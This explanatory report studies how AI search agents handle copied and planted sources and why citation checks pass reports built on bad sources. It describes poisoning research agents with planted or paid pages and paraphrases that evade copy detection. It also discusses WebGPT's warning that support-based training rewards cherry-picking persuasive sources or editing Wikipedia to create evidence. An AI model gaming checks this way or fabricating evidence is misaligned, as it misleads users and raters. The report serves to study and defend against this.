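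Asking a second agent may help less than it seems. STORM and Co-STORM shared 37 of their combined 181 recurring user-generated pages, so some altered pages would reach both. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that three agents that share a model family, document collection or search tool may provide much less independent information than three separate messages suggest.

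### When agreement is evidence

Agreement can be strong evidence when several sources address the same claim. How strong depends on how much likelier each source is to make the claim if it is true than if it is false. This number is called a likelihood ratio. If the sources are independent, their ratios multiply:

odds after = odds before × ratio of source 1 × ratio of source 2 × ratio of source 3

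Suppose a reader starts with even odds (1 to 1) that magnesium helps people fall asleep faster, then finds three pages that say it does.

| Who wrote the three pages | Likelihood ratios | Odds after | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent researchers | 4, 4, 4 | 64 to 1 | 98% |
| One researcher and two sites that copied the result | 4, 1, 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| A magnesium seller, under three names | 1, 1, 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

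The copied pages and the seller's pages add no support for the claim, because both would contain it whether it was true or false. The same is true of the 13 posts from the $14 purchase, which look like 13 sources although one customer paid for all of them.

Most real sources are neither fully independent nor exact copies. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for numerical estimates whose errors follow a normal distribution with equal variance. If the correlation between any two sources' errors is ρ, then k sources are worth this many independent ones:

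k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.5 between sources, ten sources count as 1.8 independent ones and 40 count as 1.95. However many sources a report adds, the total stays below 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so here it never reaches two.

The formula doesn't hold exactly for yes-or-no claims, but the pattern is similar. Shao and colleagues calculated how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth when each is right 65% of the time. The answer was 3 with no correlation between the reports, 1.7 with a correlation of 0.3, 1.3 with 0.6, and 1 with complete dependence.

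In medicine, separate journal articles can draw on the same evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that models give too much credit to evidence from a single trial. It counts evidence as independent only if it comes from a distinct study, trial or group of participants. Three reputable health sites, for example, could all recommend magnesium based on the same small trial.

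### How often do sources share an origin?

Copying is common in news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher, because many of the matching articles were outside the sample. Of 150 matched pairs that the study classified, 52 were stories from a news agency, 40 were shared between outlets with the same owner, 22 were syndicated and eight reproduced a press release. Another 27 were false matches, mostly caused by shared text such as login pages. This copying isn't dishonest, but it means that a claim printed in ten newspapers may come from only one reporter.

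AI answers often cite several pages with a common origin. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, the search assistant of the Chinese company Tencent. They traced the cited pages to their original sources, or "evidence roots". In 85 of the answers (33.2%), several cited pages had too few independent roots to count as separate support.

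Sources with shared origins made the answers look better supported than they were, but didn't make them wrong, since all 256 had already passed a check for correctness. The figure comes from one service, and a different mix of questions could change it.

### Language models count copies as confirmation

An agent could correct for shared origins if its model gave less weight to repeated information. Metales and colleagues tested whether models do this, using 80 false claims about invented people so that the models couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Each model saw one news report or three identical ones from different invented outlets, then judged whether the claim was true.

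| Model | Accepted after one report | After three copies | After three copies, labeled as reprints of one story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models treated the copies as confirmation, and the label made no significant difference to them. For the Gemini models, the rise from one report to three was not statistically significant, and Flash already accepted almost any claim backed by a single report. Pro rejected every labeled claim, including true ones, although it accepted most claims backed by one unlabeled report. The "one source" label should have lowered its confidence only to the level for a single report.

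Pro accepted false claims more often when the copies were worded differently. It accepted all 80 when the three reports used different wording, even though nothing showed that their authors had gathered the information separately.

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) found a related effect with real web pages. The study gave four models documents that opposed their initial answers to disputed yes-or-no questions. Paraphrases of a single document changed the answer in 70% to 77% of cases, and distinct documents changed it in 63% to 68%. But when an answer changed, it took fewer distinct documents on average (1.3 to 1.5) than paraphrases (1.7 to 2.2), so each new document still had more influence early on. *Whose Facts Win?* also reports that all of its models preferred repeated information when the repetition added no new source. Prompts about credibility and repetition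 weakened this preference but did not remove it.

Telling the model to count each source once can reduce the error from copied reports, but it can also make the model ignore useful evidence. Shao and colleagues tested that instruction on newer models, using puzzles with an exact correct probability. When reports from the same source had independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction perfectly, and their answers moved further from the correct probability because they ignored real evidence. The instruction hurt Claude Haiku 5.5's answers when the reports were independent and helped when they were copies. The prompts stated how dependent the reports were, but web pages rarely do, so a real agent would first have to work that out.

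### Finding the copiers

Computer scientists were working on that problem long before AI search. Truth discovery is the task of estimating, from many sources' conflicting answers, which answers are right and how accurate each source is. Each estimate depends on the other, so the methods start with a guess and repeatedly update each estimate using the other until the results settle.

TruthFinder, an early method from Yin and colleagues (2007), computes the probability of a claim as the chance that at least one source making it is right (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, *Integrating Conflicting Data*, 2009). For three sources that are each 80% accurate, that gives 99.2% (1 − 0.2³), even if two of them copied the third. TruthFinder lowers such figures with a general damping factor, but it doesn't detect copying.

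Dong and colleagues look for copying between sources by checking for shared mistakes. Two good sources will often agree on the right answer, so that agreement is little evidence of copying. But a question can have many wrong answers, and independent sources seldom give the same one. In their example, five sources list where five researchers work. Source 1 is entirely correct, and sources 4 and 5 copy from source 3.

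| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
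| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A majority vote gets Dewitt, Carey and Halevy wrong, because source 3 in effect votes three times.

To see how the method detects copying, suppose that sources are wrong 20% of the time, that each question has ten equally likely wrong answers, and that a copier copies 80% of its answers. Two independent sources then give the same wrong answer 0.4% of the time (0.2² ÷ 10). If one copies from the other, the figure is 16%. Each shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying, relative to independence, by about 40. A shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.2, and a disagreement cuts them to a fifth.

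Sources 3 and 4 share three mistakes and two correct answers, which multiplies the odds of copying by more than 90,000 (40.2³ × 1.2²). Sources 1 and 2 share three correct answers and disagree twice, which reduces the odds to about 7% of their starting value (1.2³ × 0.2²).

These calculations assume that the right answers are known. At first they aren't, so the method starts with rough estimates of copying, gives suspected copiers less weight, picks the most likely answers and repeats the process. In the example, this gives the right answer for four of the five researchers. Giving more weight to accurate sources also corrects the fifth, Carey. TruthFinder accepted every entry from source 3.

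Later work kept the same principle but found limits to it. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that the test fails when a source copies from a good one, because there are few mistakes to share. Sources can also be related without copying, for example if they use similar software to extract their data. The basic method is also hard to scale because it compares every pair of sources, and a million sources form about 500 billion pairs. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) proposes shortcuts. It also shows that disagreement is common even on simple facts, citing a study in which websites gave conflicting values for 70% of stock and flight data items.

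These methods suit tables better than research reports. They need sources that answer many of the same questions, while the pages cited in a report may have only one or two claims in common. A newly planted page also has no record of past mistakes for these methods to use.

### What machine paraphrasing breaks

The usual way to find copies of ordinary prose is to look for shared wording. Metales and colleagues compared articles by the five-word sequences they shared. This method linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original. But when three language models each rewrote 200 articles, keeping every fact, name and number, it found none of the 600 rewrites.

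Even a detector that catches 92% of copies can fail if someone publishes many of them. Suppose a system accepts a claim only after finding two independent sources, and someone publishes an original and ten edited copies. The detector has a 57% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) of missing at least one copy, which the system would then count as a second source. More copies raise that chance.

To catch paraphrases, the team compared names, numbers, dates and quotations instead of wording. Their score is the share of these items in the later article that don't appear in the earlier one:

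novelty = new items in the later article ÷ all items in the later article

An article with 20 items, four of them new, scores 0.2. The test treats any article that scores below 0.4 as a copy. It caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. When phi4 was instructed to add a few invented details, the test caught 74% of its rewrites.

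The test did much worse on articles rewritten by journalists. It flagged 11 (17%) of 63 pairs of real articles that drew on the same source, because reporters who rework an agency story or a press release usually add new names and figures. The test is therefore much better at detecting machine rewrites of a single article than shared origins in general.

Removing detected copies still helped. The team inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and showed phi4 only one report from each group of copies. This reduced the share of false claims phi4 accepted from between 57% and 67% to 9% for plain copies, 14% for rewrites and 34% for rewrites with invented details. The share of true claims accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2.

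Coordinated sources that don't copy each other remain an unsolved problem. If the magnesium seller pays five bloggers to write their own reviews, the reviews may have no wording or details in common. Both of the team's tests would count them as five independent sources unless someone found out about the payments.

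## Why does a citation check pass a report built on bad sources?

A citation check tests whether each cited page supports the sentence that cites it, but doesn't test whether the page is right. If a magnesium seller pays five bloggers for favorable reviews, a research agent can cite all five and still pass. A report can therefore score 95% even if more than a quarter of its supported claims are false.

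### What a citation checker does

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, describe a checker for deep research reports that follows the usual steps. A parser, which is ordinary software without a language model, finds the citations and splits the report into sentences, treating each one as a claim. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the parser also applies it to the uncited sentences before it. The software then fetches every cited page and runs three tests on each pair of claim and page:

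- Link Works: does the page open?
- Relevant Content: is the page about the same topic as the claim?
- Fact Check: does the page support the facts, numbers and dates in the claim?

A language model answers the last two questions with yes or no. A claim fails Fact Check if the page contradicts it, the page doesn't mention it, or the model can't determine whether the page supports it. The score for each test is the share of pairs that pass.

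Fact Check compares a claim only with the cited page, so it doesn't detect errors in the page itself, even though Onweller and colleagues call its results "factual accuracy". A satirical Facebook post led an AI Overview to name Jake Paul the winner of a fight that hadn't started. The post would pass all three tests, because the page opens, is about the fight and names Paul as the winner.

Other checkers differ in the details. Vykopal and colleagues rewrite each factual statement so that it makes sense on its own, split the cited pages into 500-character pieces, and give the judging model the five pieces that best match the statement. These choices can change the score, for example if the five pieces leave out a qualification that appears elsewhere on the page. But the model still gets no outside evidence about whether the page is right.

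### Support and truth

Researchers separated support from truth on purpose. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, call a statement s "attributable to identified sources" if the system provides a set of passages P and a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence:

According to P, s.

In their example, a user asks a chatbot about George Harrison's first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, and then how old he was when it came out. The chatbot answers that he was 25. The cited passage gives his date of birth, February 25, 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968, but not his age. A reader can work out the age from the dates, so the passage supports the answer.

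If the passage gave the wrong birth year, 1953, the test would pass the false answer that Harrison was 15 and fail the true answer that he was 25.

Rashkin and colleagues accept that their measure can pass a statement drawn from a bad source. They check statements against the source without judging whether they are factual, and leave source quality to other measures that people can use alongside theirs. Citation recall and precision use the same kind of test. It is a mistake to read a support rate as the share of a report that is true.

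### Twenty claims, 95% supported

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a research agent writes a 20-claim report on sleep. One claim isn't supported by the page it cites. Fourteen rest on pages from health agencies and journals, which are right 95% of the time. The other five rest on a page the magnesium seller planted, which is right 10% of the time.

| Source | Supported claims | Chance that the page is right | Expected true claims |
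|---|---|---|---|
| Health agencies and journals | 14 | 95% | 13.3 |
| Planted page | 5 | 10% | 0.5 |
| Total | 19 | – | 13.8 |

The checker's score is 95%, because the cited pages support 19 of the 20 claims. But only about 13.8 of those 19 claims (73%) can be expected to be true. If the planted page were right every time, the expected number would rise to 18.3 (96%), and the score would still be 95%.

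If the agent deletes the one unsupported claim, the support rate rises to 100%, but the expected share of true claims among the remaining claims stays at 73%. The deleted claim may have been true, since the checker only found that the cited page didn't support it.

### Measuring support and suitability together

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) scored each citation on both whether the source supported the claim and what type of source it was. The researchers took 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, with 400 from each of 28 communities. They chose communities, such as medicine, law, personal finance and home improvement, where good answers require expertise, the questions bear on real decisions, and companies have a reason to influence the answers.

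Between March 26 and April 9, 2026, the team put the questions to ten models with web search, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. The 112,000 answers contained about 1.27 million citations. The CiteTrace dataset consists of the 761,495 citations (60%) that the team could retrieve and score.

Each citation has three scores from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counts as a failure:

- Fidelity is how accurately the citing sentence reflects the page. A 5 means that the page supports the sentence, and a 1 means that the claim isn't on the page at all.
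- Suitability comes from a table that rates six types of publisher for each of ten subjects. A forum gets a 1 for medicine but a 5 for programming, where developers rely on sites like Stack Overflow.
- Alignment is whether the page's purpose fits what the user wants. A sales page scores low for a question about facts.

GPT-4o-mini assigned the five labels behind these scores, such as the page's subject and type of publisher. To test it, three people labeled 200 examples for each of the five tasks. The model's agreement with the majority had a Cohen's kappa between 0.80 and 0.86, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team filled in the suitability table themselves, then asked 100 experts, ten per subject, to rate its cells. Every cell was less than two points from the experts' consensus.

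Suitability is probably less reliable than these figures suggest, because it depends on two labels, the page's subject and its publisher type. In the test samples, GPT-4o-mini got the subject right 83.5% of the time and the publisher type right 83.0% of the time. If the errors were independent, it would get both right for only about 69% of pages. But many of those errors wouldn't change whether a page passes, and the samples contained extra examples of rare categories.

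The suitability score is also based on the subject of the cited page, not the subject of the question. If a model cited a personal cooking blog to answer a medical question, the blog would get a 4, the score for blogs on everyday subjects.

### Faithful models, weaker sources

Overall, 30.6% of citations failed on fidelity, 27.1% on suitability and 5.1% on alignment. The fidelity scoring is lenient, because a citation passes with a 3 even when the page argues the opposite of the sentence that cites it. Only 61.2% of citations got a 5.

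In the table, "unfaithful" citations failed on fidelity and "unsuitable" citations failed on suitability. The last two columns show where each model's citations came from.

| Model | Unfaithful | Unsuitable | Official institutions | Blogs and social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 12.8% | 31.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 31.7% | 11.8% | 34.5% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 18.0% | 31.5% | 13.3% | 36.2% |
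| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 33.5% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 30.1% | 12.3% | 32.9% |
| Sonar | 34.1% | 30.0% | 15.8% | 33.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 40.5% | 24.8% | 19.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 41.8% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 42.6% | 24.6% | 19.3% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.9% | 14.2% | 31.2% | 13.0% |

Models that chose more credible sources often represented them less accurately. The rank correlation between the two failure rates is −0.85. GPT-5 drew heavily on official institutions but often attributed claims to them that weren't on the cited page, while the Claude models represented their sources accurately but relied more on blogs.

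How the team extracted sentences may explain part of this pattern. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took two sentences around each citation marker, which could include text the citation did not cover. Anthropic's and Google's interfaces returned ready-made blocks of text. In a published example from Claude Haiku, the "cited sentence" matches the page almost word for word. If Anthropic's blocks contain quotations from the page instead of the model's own sentences, Claude's fidelity would be high because the check would be comparing the page's text with itself.

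But the pattern also appears among the three companies whose citations the team extracted in the same way. Perplexity had the lowest unfaithful rate of the three (28.2%) and the highest unsuitable rate (30.5%). OpenAI had the highest unfaithful rate (43.8%) and the lowest unsuitable rate (11.7%). xAI was in between on both.

A model can do better on a citation check without choosing better sources. Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro, for example, had about half the unfaithful rate of Sonar, but its sources were no more suitable. xAI's reasoning model did no better than its plain one on either measure. Seo and colleagues found that differences between companies accounted for 96% of the variation in suitability among the ten models, which suggests that the choice of sources depends mainly on each company's search system. But they couldn't observe the search step separately, and differences between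 models explained only about 4% of the variation between individual citations.

### One citation in five

A citation check can catch unfaithful citations, but it passes faithful but unsuitable ones. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, faithful but unsuitable citations would make up 18.8% of all citations (69.4% × 27.1%). Seo and colleagues publish enough overlaps to calculate the share more directly. In their data, 22.2% of citations failed only on fidelity, 19.8% only on suitability, 2.2% only on alignment, and 0.4% on all three.

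That leaves three unknown overlaps, which are the citations that failed on exactly two scores. Call them FS (fidelity and suitability), FA (fidelity and alignment) and SA (suitability and alignment). In percentages of all citations:

22.2 + FS + FA + 0.4 = 30.6

19.8 + FS + SA + 0.4 = 27.1

2.2 + FA + SA + 0.4 = 5.1

The solution is FS = 6.2, FA = 1.8 and SA = 0.7. Faithful but unsuitable citations therefore make up about 20.5% of the total (19.8% + 0.7%).

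| | Suitable | Unsuitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 48.9% | 20.5% | 69.4% |
| Unfaithful | 24.0% | 6.6% | 30.6% |
| Total | 72.9% | 27.1% | 100% |

A perfect checker that removed every unfaithful citation would slightly raise the share of citations to unsuitable sources, from 27.1% to 29.5% (20.5 ÷ 69.4).

Seo and colleagues conclude that the failures are statistically independent, because the share of citations that failed on all three scores matches the product of the three failure rates. But if the failures were independent, 8.3% of citations would be both unfaithful and unsuitable. The calculated share is somewhat lower, at 6.6%, which fits the trade-off between models.

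A claim can be true even if the source cited for it is unsuitable. When asked why people should avoid exercise after donating blood, Claude Haiku cited a fitness app's blog that warns of dizziness, bleeding and bruising. The citation got a 5 for fidelity and a 1 for suitability, but the advice may well be correct. On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, although some cited the US National Institutes of Health and others cited marketing blogs. CiteTrace doesn't measure truth, so the 20.5% isn't a rate of false claims.

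Pages about medicine, law and finance were rated unsuitable more often (38.3%) than other pages (21.1%). Some of this difference comes from the suitability table, which gives every type of publisher at least a 3 for everyday subjects, shopping and travel, and social and professional matters, so citations on those subjects can't be rated unsuitable.

The unscored 40% of citations could also change the rates. About two-thirds of forum pages failed to load, and many of those would have counted as unsuitable for medicine or law. But the team also had trouble with PDFs, and many of those were research papers and official documents that would have scored well. The team describes its rates as lower bounds, which is plausible but not certain for suitability.

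### How selection widens the gap

The 20-claim example treats the agent's choice of pages as fixed. In practice, an agent that has to support its claims may favor pages that make claims easy to support, and publishers can write planted pages to do this.

Suppose a report states that magnesium helps people fall asleep faster and cites a health agency's page, which says that small studies suggest magnesium may help some people. A strict checker would reject the citation because the report dropped the qualifications. Seo and colleagues call this error amplification and found it in 7.1% of citations. If the report instead cites a magnesium seller's page that makes the claim without qualification, the same sentence passes, even though the claim is just as doubtful and the source is worse.

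Any page that supports a false claim must be wrong on that point, so if a system keeps the claim, a perfect citation check will reject every accurate page and accept only mistaken ones. This is a particular risk for methods that write the text first and add citations afterwards, because they search for pages that support a sentence they have already written. In a data void, a planted page may be the only one that supports it.

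Training a system to give supported answers, or selecting answers by their support rate, could have a similar effect. A second draft of the 20-claim report might cite only pages that are right 95% of the time, but go beyond what they say in three of its 20 claims. Its support rate would be 85%, and about 16 of its 17 supported claims would likely be true. The first draft has a support rate of 95%, but only about 14 of its 19 supported claims are likely to be true. A system that keeps the draft with the higher support rate would choose the first.

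Nakano, Hilton and colleagues anticipated this problem in *WebGPT* (2021). They trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references. They then trained a reward model on human comparisons of the answers and used it to score new ones. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score.

The references made answers easier for labelers to evaluate. Claims can be technical, subjective or vague, so labelers find it very hard to judge whether they are true. They can much more easily judge whether a set of sources supports a claim, and they agree with each other more often when they do. But Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure encourages a model to cherry-pick sources that will persuade labelers instead of representing the evidence fairly. OpenAI wrote on its website that citations will eventually "not be enough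 to evaluate factual accuracy".

WebGPT's reward depended on the trustworthiness of its sources as well as on whether they supported its answers. Labelers had instructions for rating trustworthiness, and Microsoft's Bing filtered the search results. Even so, the model sometimes quoted highly unreliable pages. When it was asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, its answer was that thought alone can make a wish come true.

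The evidence that WebGPT was already cherry-picking is weak. Nakano and colleagues point to its tendency to accept the assumptions built into a question, but that could have come from GPT-3. WebGPT also answered more truthfully than GPT-3 on a test of common misconceptions, so training it to give references didn't make it worse overall. The paper's warning about cherry-picking is mainly a prediction about more capable models.

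The WebGPT paper also considers the risk that a model creates its own evidence. If WebGPT had been able to fill in web forms, it could have edited Wikipedia to produce a reliable-looking reference, and training might have reinforced this behavior. The paper rates the risk as very low because WebGPT could only send searches and follow links, but an agent that can post online wouldn't have that limit.

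### Aren't most cited sources credible?

Most of the rated sources that AI search cites are credible, so the gap between support and truth may be small on average. In the 2025 test by Vykopal and colleagues, non-credible sources supported at most 1.4% of an assistant's factual statements. Even if all of those statements were false, they would lower the accuracy of the supported statements by less than two percentage points. The 20-claim report, in which a planted page supports a quarter of the claims, is far from typical.

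But many sources have a mixed credibility rating or none. GPT-5's cited sources supported 84.5% of its factual statements, while those rated credible supported 75.5%. For claims about local matters in various countries, the figures were 82.7% and 63.9%. Non-credible sources supported only 2.9% of the local statements, so most of that gap probably comes from sources with a mixed rating or none. These comparisons are approximate because the judging model assessed each group of sources separately. For Qwen Chat's health answers, the figure for credible sources was even higher than the figure for all sources.

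This also helps explain why CiteTrace reports so many more unsuitable sources than Vykopal and colleagues report non-credible ones. Vykopal and colleagues counted satire and sites with a poor record for accuracy, while Seo and colleagues, in CiteTrace, judged the type of publisher. A careful doctor's personal blog would count as unsuitable in CiteTrace but not as non-credible in the other study. Neither study measured how many of the cited pages were wrong.

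An average is also a poor guide to any single report. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated attack, altering one page per topic was often enough to get an invented product into a report. If the report repeated the recommendation and cited the altered page, a citation check would have passed the claim, because the page did recommend the product. A reader who sees only the support rate can't tell such a report from an ordinary one.

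### What citation checks are good for

Citation checks are still worth running because unsupported claims are common. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on research questions from two existing benchmarks. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of cited pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of claims passed Fact Check. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's links worked and 93.7% of its cited pages were relevant, yet only 47.7% of its claims passed. Someone who only clicked a few links to see whether the pages were on topic would have missed most of these errors.

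When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (actions such as running a search) from 2 to 150, the share of claims that passed Fact Check fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Link and relevance scores stayed above 92%. The researchers suggest that the models had trouble keeping facts straight across so many sources. The parser may also have lowered the Fact Check scores. It applies a citation to all the uncited sentences before it, so a report with long passages between citations could score lower even if each citation supports the sentence it follows.

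A failed check doesn't prove a claim is false. In one CiteTrace example, GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die, citing the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. GPT-4o-mini gave the citation a fidelity score of 1 because the figure wasn't on the page. But the page lists an estimated 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, which gives a survival rate of 99.4% (1 − 0.921 ÷ 146.6). Rashkin and colleagues allow arithmetic on the cited passages, so the figure itself would count as supported under their definition.

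Besides a score, a checker produces a record of which pages each claim relies on. If someone later discovers that the magnesium seller planted a page, they can use that record to find the five claims in the report that need a new source or must be removed.

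## Do readers and raters notice weak sources?

Citation checks don't assess the quality of the cited pages, so readers and raters have to judge it themselves. Raters' choices between answers may also help train AI models. But few readers open the links, and people tend to prefer answers with more citations even when the cited pages are irrelevant.

### Few readers open the links

The best evidence on clicks comes from *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), which tracked the browsing of 900 US adults through software on their devices in March 2025. About 18% of their 68,879 distinct Google searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked a source cited in the Overview on about 1% of visits to results pages with an Overview, and an ordinary result on 8%. On pages without an Overview, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

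The 1% may be somewhat too low. The team counted only the first three links in each Overview, and 88% of the Overviews cited three or more sources, according to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, an earlier report on the same data. The team also collected the result pages in April, so some links may have differed from those people saw in March. But even at three times that rate, 97% of visits would not lead to a click on a cited source.

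Many searches don't need checking, so a low click rate doesn't prove that readers are careless. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) gave 12 students a reason to check by asking them to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students still hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for some systems with less accurate references. These figures are rough because the sample was small.

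### Links raise trust a little

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether citations make people trust an answer more. In March 2024, 303 people each asked GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the short answers from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see zero, one or five citations per answer. Some people got random citations taken from other participants' questions.

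Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, but the difference between one and five was not significant. In a regression, relevant citations added 0.39 points and random ones 0.13 (0.394 − 0.268). According to the abstract, trust rose even with random citations, but the paper includes no test of whether the 0.13-point increase differs from zero. The published analysis code treats the ten ratings from each person as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

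Most participants couldn't have known that their citations were random. Each citation appeared as a number and showed its web address only when someone moved the mouse over it, which people did for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). If these checks alone had caused the average loss of 0.27 points in trust, each would have had to lower trust by about 2.7 points. But trust in the answers with random citations that people checked still averaged 7.55, about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. Some of the gap in trust between relevant and random citations is therefore probably due to chance or to differences between the groups.

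People who checked citations gave lower trust ratings, but they may have checked because they already had doubts. Finding a random citation didn't significantly lower their trust in later answers. Ding and colleagues recorded only hovering over citations, so it isn't clear how people would have reacted to the cited pages.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger randomized experiment with 4,927 US adults. Participants read text from Google's AI Overviews on nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines, and rated it on a seven-point trust scale. Adding links raised trust by 0.09 points. Replacing one link with a broken or irrelevant one changed trust by −0.02 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

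Li and Aral found that people didn't react to one bad link in an answer. They conclude more broadly that links raise trust even when they are invalid, but their data don't support this for answers with only bad links, which might have made people more suspicious.

Trust ratings don't show whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. The team varied whether Theta's answer was correct, whether it included an explanation and whether it had clickable sources. Explanations made people more likely to rely on both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to rely on right answers and less likely to rely on wrong ones.

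Links can therefore improve readers' judgment as well as raise their trust. But the experiment varied only whether sources were present, not how credible they were. If an AI system repeats a false claim from a magnesium seller's blog, a reader who opens the blog will find the same claim there.

### What experts notice

In *Search Engines in an AI Era* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2024), 21 people, most with research or technical expertise, spent 90 minutes comparing Google with Bing Copilot, Perplexity or YouChat. They asked questions about their own fields and public debates, and said what they thought as they read. All 21 complained that citations misrepresented their sources or didn't support the text. Nineteen said the answers used too few sources, and 12 distrusted some types of cited sources. One objected to "a LinkedIn post when the question is a scientific one". Twelve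 noticed that separate citations led to the same or very similar content.

Experts can therefore spot weak sources in fields they know, at least when they have time and someone asks them to comment. But the study counted complaints, so it doesn't show how many weak sources the experts missed.

The participants clicked about one source per query in the AI tools, compared with 3.8 in Google, partly because the AI tools displayed only about four sources. Participants also checked less when they agreed with the premise of a question. According to the results table, they clicked an average of 0.5 sources when a debate question matched their opinion and 1.7 when it went against it.

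### Votes that can train models

A reader who misses a weak source may be misled once. A rater's mistake can also affect later answers when a company trains its system on raters' choices, as OpenAI did with WebGPT. For example, if raters prefer answers with many links, the system may learn to add links.

The most detailed evidence on how citations affect these choices comes from volunteers, not paid raters. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, let people put their own questions to two unnamed AI models with web search and vote for the better answer. They collected 12,652 votes between March and May 2025. They then used a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates how differences between two answers affect the chance that people prefer one of them:

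Pr(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d))

Here d is the total advantage of answer A over answer B. If the answers differ in only one feature, such as the number of citations, d is that difference multiplied by the feature's coefficient. The table shows how a one-unit difference in a feature, on the paper's normalized scale, would change an even contest.

| What answer A has more of | Coefficient | Chance that people prefer A |
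|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support their claims | 0.285 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to their claims | 0.273 | 57% |
| Citations of technology platforms | 0.073 | 52% |
| Citations of social media | 0.057 | 51% |
| Citations of Wikipedia | −0.071 | 48% |

In about 800 conversations where a language model compared the claims with the cited pages, irrelevant citations had almost the same association with preference as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect.

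These results are correlations, so they don't show that users voted for answers because of their citations. Longer answers tend to make more claims and so have more citations of both kinds, and users may have liked the extra detail. The votes also measure preference, not accuracy. On a sample of 100 votes, experts agreed with users 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% expected by chance.

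When Miroyan and colleagues read some of the rejected answers, they found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad or not current enough for the question, so the lower preference for Wikipedia isn't necessarily a preference for worse sources. They sorted sources by type and did not rate their credibility.

*SciArena* (2025) has collected more than 20,000 votes from researchers on answers based on scientific literature. Experts might be harder to impress than other voters, but their votes also record which answer they prefer, and they may not have time to read the cited papers.

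### Forty pages and a support score

A paid rater comparing two reports on magnesium, each citing 40 pages, would need four hours to read all 80 pages at three minutes each. A rater who can't spend that long sees good writing, many links and perhaps a high support score from an automated check, all of which a report based on bad sources can have.

Spot checks can easily miss paid sources. If a magnesium seller paid for five of the 40 pages cited in a report, a rater who opens three at random has a 34% chance of seeing at least one of them. The rater would have to open 14 to have a 90% chance. If raters recognize a paid page as promotion only half the time, the chance of catching one by opening three pages falls to about 18%.

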